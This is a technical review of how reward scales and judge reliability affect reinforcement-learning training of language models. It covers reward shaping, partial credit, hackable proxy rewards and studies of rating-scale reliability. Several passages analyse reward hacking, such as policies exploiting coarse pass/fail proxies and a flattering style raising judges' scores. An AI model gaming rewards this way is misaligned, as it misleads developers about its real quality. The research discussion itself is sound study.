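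The theorem describes training that does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. The usual version of GRPO does, which compensates for small differences between scores but doesn't help when all the answers tie. Under GRPO, the theorem therefore matters mainly when the pass mark is far too high or low.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Developers can also give a model more feedback by rewarding progress during a task. This increases reward density, but the model may pursue the extra rewards instead of the goal. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes an early example from Randløv and Alstrøm. They rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

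Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state s of the task, such as the bicycle's position, a number Φ(s) called its potential. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward is worth if it comes one step later. If later rewards count fully, γ is 1 and the extra reward equals the change in potential, so it is a bonus when a move raises the potential and a penalty when a move lowers it.

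For example, suppose a bicycle starts three moves from the goal, each move loses 1 point, and arriving earns 100. A naive designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A more careful designer sets the potential to −9 at the start, −6 and −3 at the next two positions, and 0 at the goal, so that each move forward adds 3 points and each move back subtracts 3.

| Route | Original reward | With the naive bonus | With the potential |
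|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal, 3 moves | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One move back on the way, 5 moves | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten moves back on the way, 23 moves | 77 | 116 | 86 |

Under the naive bonus, the cyclist gains a point with every detour. Under the potential, each route earns exactly 9 points more than it did originally, so the straight route is still best. This is because the intermediate potentials cancel when the extra rewards are added up. On the straight route, the sum is

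[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The total shaping reward depends only on where the route starts and ends. If γ is less than 1, the intermediate potentials still cancel, because the formula discounts the potential of the next state by the same factor as the next reward.

The same cancellation happens when starting from the middle of the task. Shaping lowers the long-run value of every action available in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so it can't change which action is best. Klassen points out that the value drops by this amount under every policy, not just the best one, so a policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the original task. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* proves that no other kind of added reward gives this guarantee for every task, so a designer who wants to use another kind has to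 know something about the particular task.

Potential-based shaping changes the speed of learning, and the benefit depends on the potential. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora) proves that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as starting with better estimates of each action's value. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that the usefulness of shaping also depends on the learner's initial estimates and the size of the task's own rewards.

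Unlike potential-based schemes, ordinary partial credit can change which behavior earns the most reward, because the model keeps the credit when it submits an incomplete answer. Suppose a model can either attempt a full solution to a programming task, which passes every test 40% of the time and none otherwise, or write a simple program that always passes half of them. Under a pass/fail reward, the full attempt earns 0.4 on average and the simple program earns 0. With partial credit, the simple program earns 0.5 and becomes the better choice. A potential-based scheme would give half a point when a draft first passed half the tests, but take it back if the model submitted that draft.

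The guarantee is of little use in a method like GRPO that gives a whole answer a single reward. All answers to a prompt start from the same state, and the end state's potential is zero, so the extra rewards add up to the same total for each answer. Subtracting the group's average then removes that total. Potential-based shaping can help only if the training method credits individual steps.

### How partial credit can stall a model

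Partial credit can make the best answer much slower to learn, even when it doesn't change which answer is best. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) explain this in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* by working out which answers gain probability during training.

A language model assigns each answer a number, its logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. In the simplest case, where training can adjust each answer's logit separately, the update rule is

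growth of an answer's logit = its probability × its advantage

The advantage here is the answer's reward minus the average reward, not divided by the spread of the rewards. The probability appears in the rule because the model gets feedback on an answer only as often as it writes that answer. A common answer with a small advantage can therefore grow faster than a rare answer with a large one.

This example uses rewards and starting probabilities from one of Shang and colleagues' simulations. A model can write one excellent answer, one mediocre answer and three bad ones. The average reward starts at 0, so each answer's advantage initially equals its reward. The table also shows what happens if the evaluator gives the mediocre answer the same reward as a bad one. The changes are initial rates per unit of training time, calculated from Shang and colleagues' formulas.

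| | Excellent | Mediocre | Each bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 5% | 50% | 15% |
| True reward | 1 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Growth of logit, true rewards | +0.05 | +0.40 | −0.15 |
| Change in probability, true rewards | −0.004 | +0.133 | −0.043 |
| Growth of logit, mediocre answer gets −1 | +0.095 | −0.050 | −0.015 |
| Change in probability, mediocre answer gets −1 | +0.006 | −0.012 | +0.002 |

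Under the true rewards, the logits of the excellent and mediocre answers both grow, but the mediocre answer's grows eight times as fast. Because probabilities must add up to 100%, the excellent answer becomes less likely at first, even though it has the highest reward. Once the model gives the mediocre answer almost every time, the average reward is close to 0.8. The excellent answer then has an advantage of only 0.2, and the model almost never gives it, so training nearly stops. If the mediocre answer gets −1 instead, the excellent answer is the only one above average and gains probability from the start.

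Initial reward variance would not have predicted this, since it is 0.82 under the true rewards and 0.19 when the mediocre answer gets −1. But under the true rewards, the variance collapses as the model settles on the mediocre answer, and training then slows for the reason Razin and colleagues describe. A finer reward can thus speed up progress early in training and slow it later.

Shang and colleagues' stalling theorem compares how long a model takes to get close to the highest possible true reward under the two reward schemes. Let p be the starting probability of the best answer. With the true rewards, the time is at least proportional to p^(−14/13). If the mediocre answer gets the lowest reward instead, the time is at most proportional to 1/p. When p is small enough, the difference between the two times can exceed any given amount.

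The theorem's result is modest, because the ratio of the two bounds grows very slowly as p shrinks. Making p a million times smaller increases the ratio by a factor of only about 2.9. The ratio of the actual times may be larger, since the theorem gives only bounds on them. The theorem also assumes that the mediocre answer starts with more than 88% of the probability, although in the simulations the model stalled when that answer started at 50%.

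The result also depends on how similar the answers are. If the mediocre and excellent answers are similar, training that makes one more likely also makes the other more likely, so partial credit need not obstruct learning. Shang and colleagues prove that if they are similar enough, some credit for the mediocre answer may even be necessary to reach the excellent one. If training on the two answers changes the model's parameters in opposite directions, the delay is longer and the model may never reach the best answer. For example, credit for a program with one remaining bug might help a model learn to write a correct program, but credit for a program that uses a shortcut to handle only the easy cases might not.

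By the same logic, an evaluator can usually give all bad answers the same low grade without much harm, because an answer with a below-average reward generally loses probability whether it is slightly or far below average. Shang and colleagues tested this idea on 13 reward models, using a measure of accuracy that excludes ranking mistakes where the wrongly preferred answers scored below the model's average. This measure usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did. But its correlation with those results stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so it is still a poor guide to choosing a reward model.

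The theory assumes that training can calculate the exact average update over all possible answers, so a rare excellent answer always has some influence. Real training estimates that average from samples. If the model writes the excellent answer 1% of the time and the evaluator gives every other answer the same reward, 92% of groups of eight samples will contain only equally rewarded answers, and the model learns nothing from them. Without partial credit, the model may never start improving, although partial credit can also trap it on mediocre answers.

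### Experiments with pairs of instructions

Shang and colleagues observed both problems when they trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with GRPO. They added the same two instructions to each of 4,000 prompts and had the model write 96 answers per prompt. One reward gave half a point for each instruction the answer followed. The other gave a full point for following both and nothing otherwise.

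One pair of instructions required the response to start with a verb and each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. At the start of training, the model was noticeably more likely to follow one instruction than the other. With partial credit, it learned only the easier one. With the pass/fail reward, it learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest.

Chance can have such a large effect because early successes are rare. If a model follows both instructions once in a thousand answers, for example, only about 9% of groups of 96 contain a success. The model's progress then depends on whether it happens to write enough successful answers early. Partial credit was the safer choice in this experiment, but a developer who needed both instructions followed and could do several training runs would have done better with pass/fail.

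When the model was initially about equally likely to follow either instruction, both rewards tended to work well. One such pair of instructions asked for exactly 13 numbers in the response and for each word on a new line. The same overall pattern appeared with two other small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct.

Partial credit also worked for some pairs of unequal difficulty. One pair again required the response to start with a verb, this time while counting from 10 to 50 in multiples of seven. Another required using every standard punctuation mark and mentioning at least seven names from a list. The model quickly learned both instructions in each pair with partial credit, whereas with pass/fail it sometimes did equally well and sometimes failed, especially when it almost never followed both instructions at first. A gap in difficulty is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't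 reliably predict that partial credit will stall the model.

Shang and colleagues tried several pairs and reported those with representative behaviour, so these experiments can't show how common each outcome is. They suggest changing the rewards during training. They cite work in which models that almost never succeeded at first did better when trained with partial credit and then pass/fail rewards than with pass/fail rewards throughout.

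### When a coarser reward is safe

A model can learn quickly from a reward and still learn the wrong thing. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a designer can replace the true reward with a simpler proxy without any risk of this. They call a proxy hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. An unhackable proxy may treat two unequal policies as equal, but it never reverses their order. A coarse grade merges some levels and keeps the rest in order, so it might seem to be unhackable.

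Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose cleaning them is really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, but the designer gives the robot 1 point per room. This proxy is safe if the robot only chooses which rooms to clean, because two clean rooms are always worth more than one. If the kitchen is worth 3 points instead, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 points together, above cleaning only the kitchen.

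A designer can therefore ignore differences in value between items if those differences are small compared with the values themselves. A rubric that counted satisfied items would break this rule if some items were much more important than others. In Gunjal and colleagues' weighting, two optional items are together worth 0.6 and one essential item is worth 1.0, but a count would favour the two optional items.

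The robot in this example always cleans the same rooms, but a language model chooses its answers at random, so its average reward depends on the probabilities of all the answers it might give. This makes coarse grades much harder to use safely. Suppose that answers have a true quality from 0 to 100 and the pass mark is 60, so every passing answer is better than every failing one. A policy that always writes answers of quality 59 never passes, while a policy that writes an answer of quality 60 half the time and of quality 0 otherwise passes 50% of the time. The pass/fail reward favours the second policy, although its average quality is only 30.

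Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable if the set of possible policies includes all mixtures of policies. Any unhackable proxy must then rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. The problem remains even if the model is limited to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies.

A simplified version of their argument uses three answers with true rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1. Always giving the middle answer is as good as a mixture that gives the best answer 60% of the time and the worst answer otherwise. If a pass/fail proxy gives the middle answer 0, it wrongly ranks a mixture with only 30% best answers above the middle answer. Finer rewards have the same problem unless the gaps between them are exactly right. A proxy that gives the middle answer 0.7 wrongly ranks it above a mixture with 65% best answers.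 But this proxy is wrong only about mixtures with between 60% and 70% best answers, while the pass/fail proxy is wrong about every mixture with less than 60%. Both proxies are hackable by the strict definition, but the finer one has far fewer opportunities for hacking.

Skalse and colleagues prove that safe simplifications do exist when the model can choose only from a finite list of policies that all have different true rewards. A proxy can then always safely treat some of the policies as equal without treating all of them as equal. But the number it can treat as equal may be very limited. In a small task with two states and two actions, for example, a proxy can make only two of the four deterministic policies equal, because making three equal forces the fourth to be equal too. A language model's probabilities change gradually during training, so the impossibility result is a better guide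 to its situation than the results for finite lists.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. It counts any reversal, however small or unlikely to come up in training, so a hackable reward will not necessarily lead to hacking. A reversal can even be useful. In Shang and colleagues' example, lowering the mediocre answer's reward from 0.8 to −1 makes the reward hackable, because it then ranks a mixture of 30% excellent and 70% bad answers above the mediocre answer. The same change lets the model go straight to the excellent answer.

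## Measurements of how finely evaluators can score

In the mathematics of learning, an answer's reward is given, but a real evaluator may score the same essay 7 one day and 6 the next. A finer scale helps only if the evaluator can tell its extra levels apart. Psychologists have studied how well people do this since the 1920s, and AI researchers have recently begun to measure it in AI judges.

### How many levels survive the noise

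Suppose the true quality of a model's answers varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a judge's random error has a standard deviation of 1 point. If both follow normal distributions, the information that one score provides about quality is

½ · log₂(1 + 2²/1²) = ½ · log₂ 5 ≈ 1.16 bits

An error-free pass/fail grade provides one bit of information when half of the answers pass. A score that provides 1.16 bits is as informative as about 2.2 equally common levels that the judge never mixes up, whether the scale has ten levels or a hundred. This equivalent number of levels is 1/√(1 − ρ), where ρ is the score's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. In this example, ρ is 0.8.

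This is a decent judge that would rank two randomly chosen answers correctly about 85% of the time, but only 64% of the time if the answers were half a point apart in quality.

Averaging several scores helps if their errors are independent. Averaging four scores per answer would halve the error and distinguish about four levels, but distinguishing ten would take about 25 scores. Averaging doesn't remove an error that the judge repeats every time, such as a preference for long answers.

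A judge with 2.2 levels need not be limited to two grades. The table shows how much of the variation in true quality a grade accounts for with the best cutoffs.

| Number of grades | Judge without error | Judge with an error of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 51% |
| 3 | 81% | 65% |
| 5 | 92% | 74% |
| 7 | 96% | 76% |
| 10 | 98% | 78% |
| Exact scores | 100% | 80% |

Even for the noisy judge, going from two grades to three adds 14 percentage points, while going from seven grades to exact scores adds less than four. A pass/fail grade from this judge provides about 0.54 bits, less than half as much as the exact score, because many answers lie close to the cutoff and small errors push some of them across it.

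Rounding never adds information, so if a model learns better from rounded scores, the reason must be how the training method handles them. For example, rounding 7.1 down to 7 keeps GRPO from magnifying an arbitrary gap between a 7.1 and a 7, but a formula less sensitive to small gaps would also prevent this.

Asking a judge for a coarse grade is different from rounding a fine one. People may choose a number from 0 to 100 more carelessly than they would choose one of seven options. If so, the coarse scale could provide more information, because the judge's errors would be smaller.

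### How people use rating scales

In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (Preston and Colman, 2000), 149 people, most of them students, rated five aspects of the service at a shop or restaurant on each of eleven scales. Ten of the scales had from 2 to 11 options, and the other ran from 0 to 100. One to three weeks later, 129 of them filled in the questionnaire again.

| Number of options | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 101 |
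|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between first and second ratings | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Correlation with an overall rating of the place | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

People were most consistent with about seven to ten options. They were significantly less consistent with 101 options than with eight or nine, which suggests that a very fine scale can make people's ratings noisier. The differences in the second row are not statistically significant, and that row may favour fine scales because the same questionnaire asked for the overall rating as a number from 0 to 100. Respondents liked the ten-point scale best, closely followed by the seven- and nine-point scales.

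Preston and Colman recount that earlier researchers had reached very different conclusions about how many options a rating scale needs. Matell and Jacoby thought two or three could be enough, the psychologist George Miller suggested in 1956 that people can distinguish about seven, and Garner recommended more than 20. In a simulation by Cicchetti and colleagues, scales with 7 to 10 options were practically as reliable as one with 100.

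Yang, Sung and Chou (*How continuous is continuous enough?*, 2026) trace part of this disagreement to how researchers analysed their data. Some studies let people mark any point on a line but then divided the line into categories before measuring reliability, which discarded variation. Yang and colleagues cite a simulation in which reducing a continuous measure to two values lowered its reliability from 0.80 to 0.50, almost exactly the noisy judge's loss in the table.

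One study used a career-interest questionnaire that 3,434 junior high school students completed in ten formats, and analysed the continuous answers directly. Adding options beyond about seven or eight helped much less, but reliability was still highest with 101 options and with a continuous line. The study therefore did not find the drop in reliability that Preston and Colman had found.

Other studies of people also find diminishing returns from adding response options, but they disagree about where these begin. *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale* summarizes a 1980 review by Cox, who thought that two or three options were too few, that more than nine were not worthwhile, and that no single number suited every case. *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales* measured reliabilities of 0.64 to 0.67 with four options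 and 0.72 to 0.82 with eleven. *Literature review to assemble the evidence for response scales* describes an analysis of patient questionnaires in which four to six options worked best and researchers typically had to merge some options on longer scales.

Most of these studies asked people about their own feelings and experiences. Grading someone else's essay is a different task, and graders also have to agree on a standard.

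### Differences in strictness

Two evaluators can each be consistent and still give the same work different grades. *Degrading the Grade* reports that at North Carolina State University in spring 2025, one instructor of Principles of Microeconomics gave A's to 16.7% of a section, while another gave them to 80.5%. If the two groups of students performed equally well and their scores were normally distributed, the cutoffs for an A were about 1.8 standard deviations apart. Differences between the students or the teaching may explain part of the gap, but in one section the following term, 41 of the 42 students received A's.

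The paper explains such differences with a model of instructors who all know the best standard. Some grade leniently to get better evaluations, and others grade strictly because they would rather teach fewer students. Careful grading also takes effort, which in the model an instructor can save by being either very generous or very harsh. The resulting harm to students is proportional to

(average standard − best standard)² + variance of standards between instructors

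Suppose the best standard is to give A's to 50% of students. By this formula, a department where half the instructors give A's to 30% and the other half to 70% does as much harm as one where everyone gives A's to 70%, even though the first department's average is right. Penalizing instructors for straying from the department's average would reduce the variance but would not correct a wrong average. Showing students the grades each instructor gives could make matters worse, because enrollment would then respond more strongly to leniency.

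The effect of a judge's strictness on training depends on how coarse the grades are. Suppose one judge gives three answers 9, 7 and 5 points, and a stricter judge gives them 8, 6 and 4. GRPO computes the same advantages from both sets of scores. But with a pass mark of 7, two answers pass under the first judge and only one under the second. With fine scores, a judge's overall strictness therefore doesn't affect training, as long as the same judge grades the whole group. If different judges grade different answers in a group, their differences in strictness cause errors in the scores, whether the scale is coarse or fine.

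### AI judges on three ranges

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six language models score 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. Each rater scored every item three times, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Li and colleagues used an intraclass correlation to measure how well the people's average scores matched the models' average scores. The correlation equals 1 when the scores are identical and falls if one group ranks items differently or gives systematically higher scores.

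Li and colleagues found agreement of 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on the 0–10 scale and 0.840 on the 0–100 scale. They allowed fractions on all three, so a rater could give 3.7 out of 5 as easily as 74 out of 100. Because the study varied the range of the numbers and not how many levels there were, it isn't evidence for coarse scores. Agreement also didn't fall steadily as the range grew, since it was almost as high on the 0–100 scale as on the 0–5 scale.

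The best range also varied between tasks. The 0–100 scale did best for judging how similar two sentences are, and the 0–10 scale did best for open-ended answers from MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot conversations. The 0–5 scale did best on the other four benchmarks. A developer could reasonably start with 0–5 but would need to test it on their own task.

Li and colleagues also report the reliability of each group's average score on the 0–5 scale, which allows a rough estimate of how many levels one rater can distinguish. If ρ is the reliability of an average over k raters, a single rater's reliability is ρ/(k − (k − 1)ρ). The table's estimates for each benchmark come from applying this formula and then the formula for the number of levels.

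| What the raters judged | One person: reliability | Levels | One model: reliability | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences (STS-B) | 0.79 | 2.2 | 0.84 | 2.5 |
| Toxicity (ToxiGen) | 0.63 | 1.6 | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| Moral choices (MoralChoice) | 0.61 | 1.6 | 0.79 | 2.2 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.38 | 1.3 | 0.43 | 1.3 |
| Open-ended answers (MT-Bench) | 0.43 | 1.3 | 0.22 | 1.1 |
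| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.53 | 1.5 | 0.18 | 1.1 |

No single rater can reliably distinguish three levels on any of the tasks. The models agree with each other more than people do on similarity, toxicity and moral choices, but much less than people do on summaries and open-ended answers. Developers most need AI judges for those last two tasks because they have no answer key.

These estimates are rough, with only 25 items per benchmark. They may understate how finely the raters can score, because differences in strictness count as errors, even though GRPO would cancel them if one judge scored the whole group. They may also overstate it, because everything the raters agree on counts as real quality, including any bias they share. A reward also has to separate several answers to the same prompt, which may differ less than the items in a benchmark do. The judges, which included GPT-4o and the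 small Mistral-7B, all answered without a reasoning phase, so current models that reason first may do better.

The study also found that when the same model scored the same MT-Bench answers on all three ranges, agreement between its scores averaged only 0.74, after adjusting for scale length. For toxicity, the figure was about 0.95. This matters when comparing results across scales, because on subjective tasks changing the range changes some of the judgements, not just the numbers used to express them.

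### Levels that judges don't use

A fine scale can also behave much like an overly easy pass/fail test if the judge gives nearly every answer full marks. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) had the small language model Qwen2.5-7B grade written reasoning from 0 to 10, with one decimal place allowed, for 101 possible scores. Of 600 samples, 573 (95.5%) got the top score. If scores were independent, all eight answers in a group would tie at full marks 69% of the time.

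Han and colleagues also showed that the task could be learned, by training a reward model on sound pieces of reasoning and on copies with planted errors. On new mathematics problems, it scored the sound version above a flawed one 99% of the time, with averages of 0.93 for sound versions and 0.27 for flawed ones. The planted errors were of the same kinds as in its training, so it might do worse on mistakes that a model makes naturally. Still, the comparison shows that training an evaluator to tell similar answers apart can help much more than adding levels to its scale.

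Saturation of this kind is common but not universal. *Preserving What Matters* (2026) describes a team that wanted to choose between newer, cheaper models for writing summaries but found that the judge's scores no longer separated them. The average score for avoiding made-up content stayed between 9.95 and 10 across three models, three datasets and ten languages. These high scores may be partly deserved, since good summarizers may rarely invent anything, but a developer still can't use them to pick the best model.

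*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) compared judges that scored solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS models used much of the range, while two Qwen3 models mostly gave scores near 10. Rewording the prompt shifted the GPT-OSS models' scores up or down but barely changed how they ranked the solutions, with correlations above 0.9. Those rankings came from averaging 64 scores per solution, so a single score would probably be less stable.

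Coarser scales don't make judges consistent either. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judge models rate answers ten times each. At least one rating in five differed from the judge's most common score. On a 1–5 scale, a judge based on Llama 70B scored the answer that GPT-4 preferred strictly higher in only 50.1% of pairs, and one based on InternLM2.5 20B did so in 16.9%. The other pairs include ties as well as reversed rankings.

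A judge can score the same answer differently from one rating to the next, and it can also give different answers the same score. Averaging repeated ratings helps with both problems. For example, if a judge gives one answer seven 4s and three 5s, and another answer four 4s and six 5s, the averages are 4.3 and 4.6, although the two answers would often tie on a single rating.

### Whether to keep a middle grade

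Some developers have responded to unreliable scales by removing the levels between the extremes. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a model to ask good questions about research papers. They first rated sample questions from 1 to 5 for effort, evidence and grounding in the paper. More than 85% of the first quarter of ratings were 1s or 5s, so they switched to scoring each criterion 0 or 1. The three scores still add up to one of four possible totals, from 0 to 3.

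This change probably lost little, because raters seldom used the other three levels. Their ratings don't show that people in general can't use a middle grade, because the raters were the paper's own authors, and questions about a paper may in fact tend to be either well grounded in it or not grounded at all.

The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company StepFun, describes a similar decision for a model that writes research reports. AI judges first marked each rubric item as fully, partially or not satisfied, for rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. Different judges agreed less with each other, and with human experts, about "partially satisfied" than about the other two grades. StepFun therefore changed the value of partial satisfaction to 0 for items that describe a desirable feature and to 1 for items that describe a fault, so that a partial fault receives the full penalty.

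Low agreement on a middle grade doesn't necessarily mean the grade should be removed. Suppose two judges both have the 1-point error from the earlier example, and the cutoffs make all three grades equally common. The second judge agrees with the first 72% of the time when the first gives the top or bottom grade, but only 50% of the time when the first gives the middle grade, even though both are equally accurate at every level of quality. The rates differ because errors can push an answer out of the middle grade in two directions, but out of the top or bottom grade in only one. The three grades still account for 63% of the variation in quality, and merging the middle and bottom grades reduces this to 48%.

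StepFun also wanted to keep the model from earning rewards with low-quality work. This argument is about incentives and would hold even if the judges agreed perfectly.

In *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, Cole (2026) argues for keeping at least three grades, because pass/fail verdicts can hide large changes in a model's answers. Suppose a judge's underlying scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the pass mark is 60. About 16% of answers pass. If training lowers the mean to 40 and raises the standard deviation to 20, about 16% still pass, although the average score is ten points lower. Each score is now twice as far from the pass mark, but on the same side of it. A developer who sees only pass/fail verdicts can't detect this change, however many answers the judge grades.

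A middle grade starting at 45 points would reveal the change, because the share of answers above 45 would fall from 69% to 40%. Cole proves that adding a middle grade reveals such changes if scores follow normal distributions and the cutoffs stay fixed. A single cutoff gives one equation for two unknowns, the mean and the spread, and another cutoff gives the second equation. The result also holds for several criteria at once, but each needs its own middle grade.

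To test this, Cole used an AI judge's grades of a small model's answers to mathematics and science problems. The judge applied seven criteria to each of the two sets, giving 14 cases. In each case, Cole stretched the scores on one criterion by half, which left every pass/fail verdict unchanged. With three grades and 1,024 answers, a statistical test detected the stretch at least 96.5% of the time. That figure is optimistic because the test used both the original and the stretched distribution, which a developer would not know.

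Cole notes further limits. The stretches were artificial, and searches among the model's natural answers found no perfectly hidden change. The statistical model of ordinary improvement fitted the mathematics and science data only approximately and failed on HealthBench, a set of medical questions. Nobody checked the judge against human graders.

More grades also can't expose every kind of reward hacking. If a flattering style raises the scores on all criteria in the same pattern as real improvement, even exact scores look like progress. Cole constructed two sets of answers that had identical tables of grades but differed in implied accuracy by 18 percentage points. Telling such cases apart requires outside evidence, such as an answer key.

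Cole's guarantee also depends on judges applying the middle grade consistently, but StepFun found that they did not. In Cole's data, the cutoffs appeared to drift during training by more than chance would explain, and Cole advises developers to monitor this and recalibrate. But Cole's proof concerns the grades that the judge reports, and the reward need not use all of them. A developer who distrusts "partially satisfied" as a reward can reward only full satisfaction and still track how often the judge reports the middle grade.

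## Training experiments that vary the number of reward levels

Extra reward levels give a model more differences between answers to learn from, but some of those differences will be errors if the judge can't tell the levels apart. To find out which effect is larger, researchers can train the same model twice on the same prompts, changing only the reward scale, and test both versions. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 made this comparison, most of them as a side experiment. All five trained small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

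Training results also vary by chance, for example because the model samples different answers in each run. A difference in results between two reward scales is therefore informative only if it is larger than the differences between repeated runs on the same scale.

### True or false against 0 to 10

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough comparison in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. They trained two language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, to answer medical or scientific questions that came with rubrics. An AI judge, either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B, graded each rubric item separately, using either true/false verdicts or whole numbers from 0 to 10. The reward combined these grades using the items' weights. Training used GRPO with eight answers per prompt. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the trained models' answers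 to four sets of test questions.

The 0–10 scale allowed partial credit within an item. Under true/false grading, the judge had to answer "false" if any required part of the item was missing. An answer that gave two of three required warnings would earn nothing for that item, but might get a 6 or 7 on the 0–10 scale.

Even the true/false verdicts added up to a fairly fine reward. With ten items of equal weight, true/false verdicts give 11 possible totals and the 0–10 scale gives 101. The experiment therefore can't show how either reward would compare with a single pass/fail grade.

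The table shows how much the average test score changed when the judge used the 0–10 scale instead of true/false. Bold marks changes larger than the sum of the two results' standard deviations, which is a rough test for noise.

| Judge and trained model | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.001 | −0.011 | +0.029 | **+0.031** |
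| Weaker judge, Qwen3-1.7B | −0.008 | +0.002 | −0.003 | **−0.011** |
| Stronger judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.006 | +0.005 | +0.019 | **+0.015** |
| Stronger judge, Qwen3-1.7B | **+0.008** | +0.005 | **+0.032** | −0.002 |

The finer scale won 10 of the 16 comparisons, which by itself is weak evidence that it is better. If the scales were equally good and the comparisons independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 45% of the time. But the finer scale won seven of eight comparisons with the stronger judge and only three of eight with the weaker one. All three bold gaps with the stronger judge favour the finer scale, while one of the two with the weaker judge favours the finer scale and the other favours the coarser one.

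With the stronger judge, the finer scale raised scores by 0.011 on average. Replacing the weaker judge with the stronger one while keeping true/false verdicts raised scores by about the same amount. Each trained model took two of the four tests, so the table contains fewer independent results than it appears to.

The true/false prompt asked the judge to explain its verdict before giving it, while the 0–10 prompt listed the score before the explanation. This difference may also have affected the results. In a separate experiment with true/false verdicts, Zhang and colleagues found that training generally worked better when the judge gave its verdict first. They suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken explanation and then stick to it.

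It is therefore fairer to compare the 0–10 scale with true/false verdicts that also came first. With the weaker judge, true/false then does better in all eight comparisons, by 0.015 on average. With the stronger judge, the 0–10 scale still does better in seven of eight and is ahead by about 0.01 on average. This would be expected if extra levels help only when the judge can use them reliably.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the finer scale's gains partly to fewer ties between answers. The share of tied pairs fell in all eight combinations of model, judge and subject. But under true/false verdicts, only about 3% to 8% of groups were completely tied, so nearly all groups already provided a training signal.

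Another of their results suggests that ties may do less harm than expected. When GPT-OSS-20B graded Qwen3-1.7B's medical answers as true or false without explaining its verdicts, 69% of pairs tied and 39% of groups were completely tied, compared with 35% and 6% when it explained them first. Yet the trained models did about equally well, with scores of 0.262 and 0.261 on HealthBench and 0.323 and 0.321 on RaR-Medicine. The tie rates cover only the first 80 training steps of one run, but the results are a reason not to choose a scale by its tie rate, since a tie between two equally good answers does no harm.

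The finer scale did not make the judges clearly better at grading. Judged against the consensus of three larger models, GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate on the 0–10 scale in all four of its set-ups. But the judges' repeated verdicts agreed more closely on the 0–10 scale in seven of eight set-ups. These measures are hard to compare across scales, because a change from 6 to 7 counts as 90% agreement while a change from true to false counts as none.

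Zhang and colleagues also tried a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which served as its own judge. The 0–10 scale did better in three of four comparisons, with the largest gain on ResearchQA, from 0.575 to 0.599. These figures are the best scores reached during training, with no measure of variation between runs, so they add only a little support.

### Four ratings against eleven

In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a much larger difference, in favour of the coarser scale. They trained Qwen3-8B to check solutions to programming problems. The model rated a correct and an incorrect solution side by side, and its reward depended on how far it rated the correct one above the other. One scale had four ratings (−2, −1, 1 and 2), and the other had the eleven whole numbers from 0 to 10.

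On new programming problems, the model with four ratings put the correct solution first in 56% of attempts, compared with 37% for the model with eleven. On mathematics problems, which were not in the training data, the four-rating model scored 53% and the eleven-rating model 50%. The tests contained 196 programming problems and 157 mathematics problems, so the choice of problems could easily explain the 3-point gap in mathematics but not the 19-point gap in programming. It is unknown how much the result would change if the training were repeated.

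The model with eleven ratings was more inconsistent than incapable. With 16 attempts at each programming problem, it was right at least once on 85% of them, compared with 83% for the model with four ratings. But its average accuracy was 37%, lower than the 45% expected from choosing both ratings at random from 0 to 10. It may have often given both solutions the same rating, which counts as a failure.

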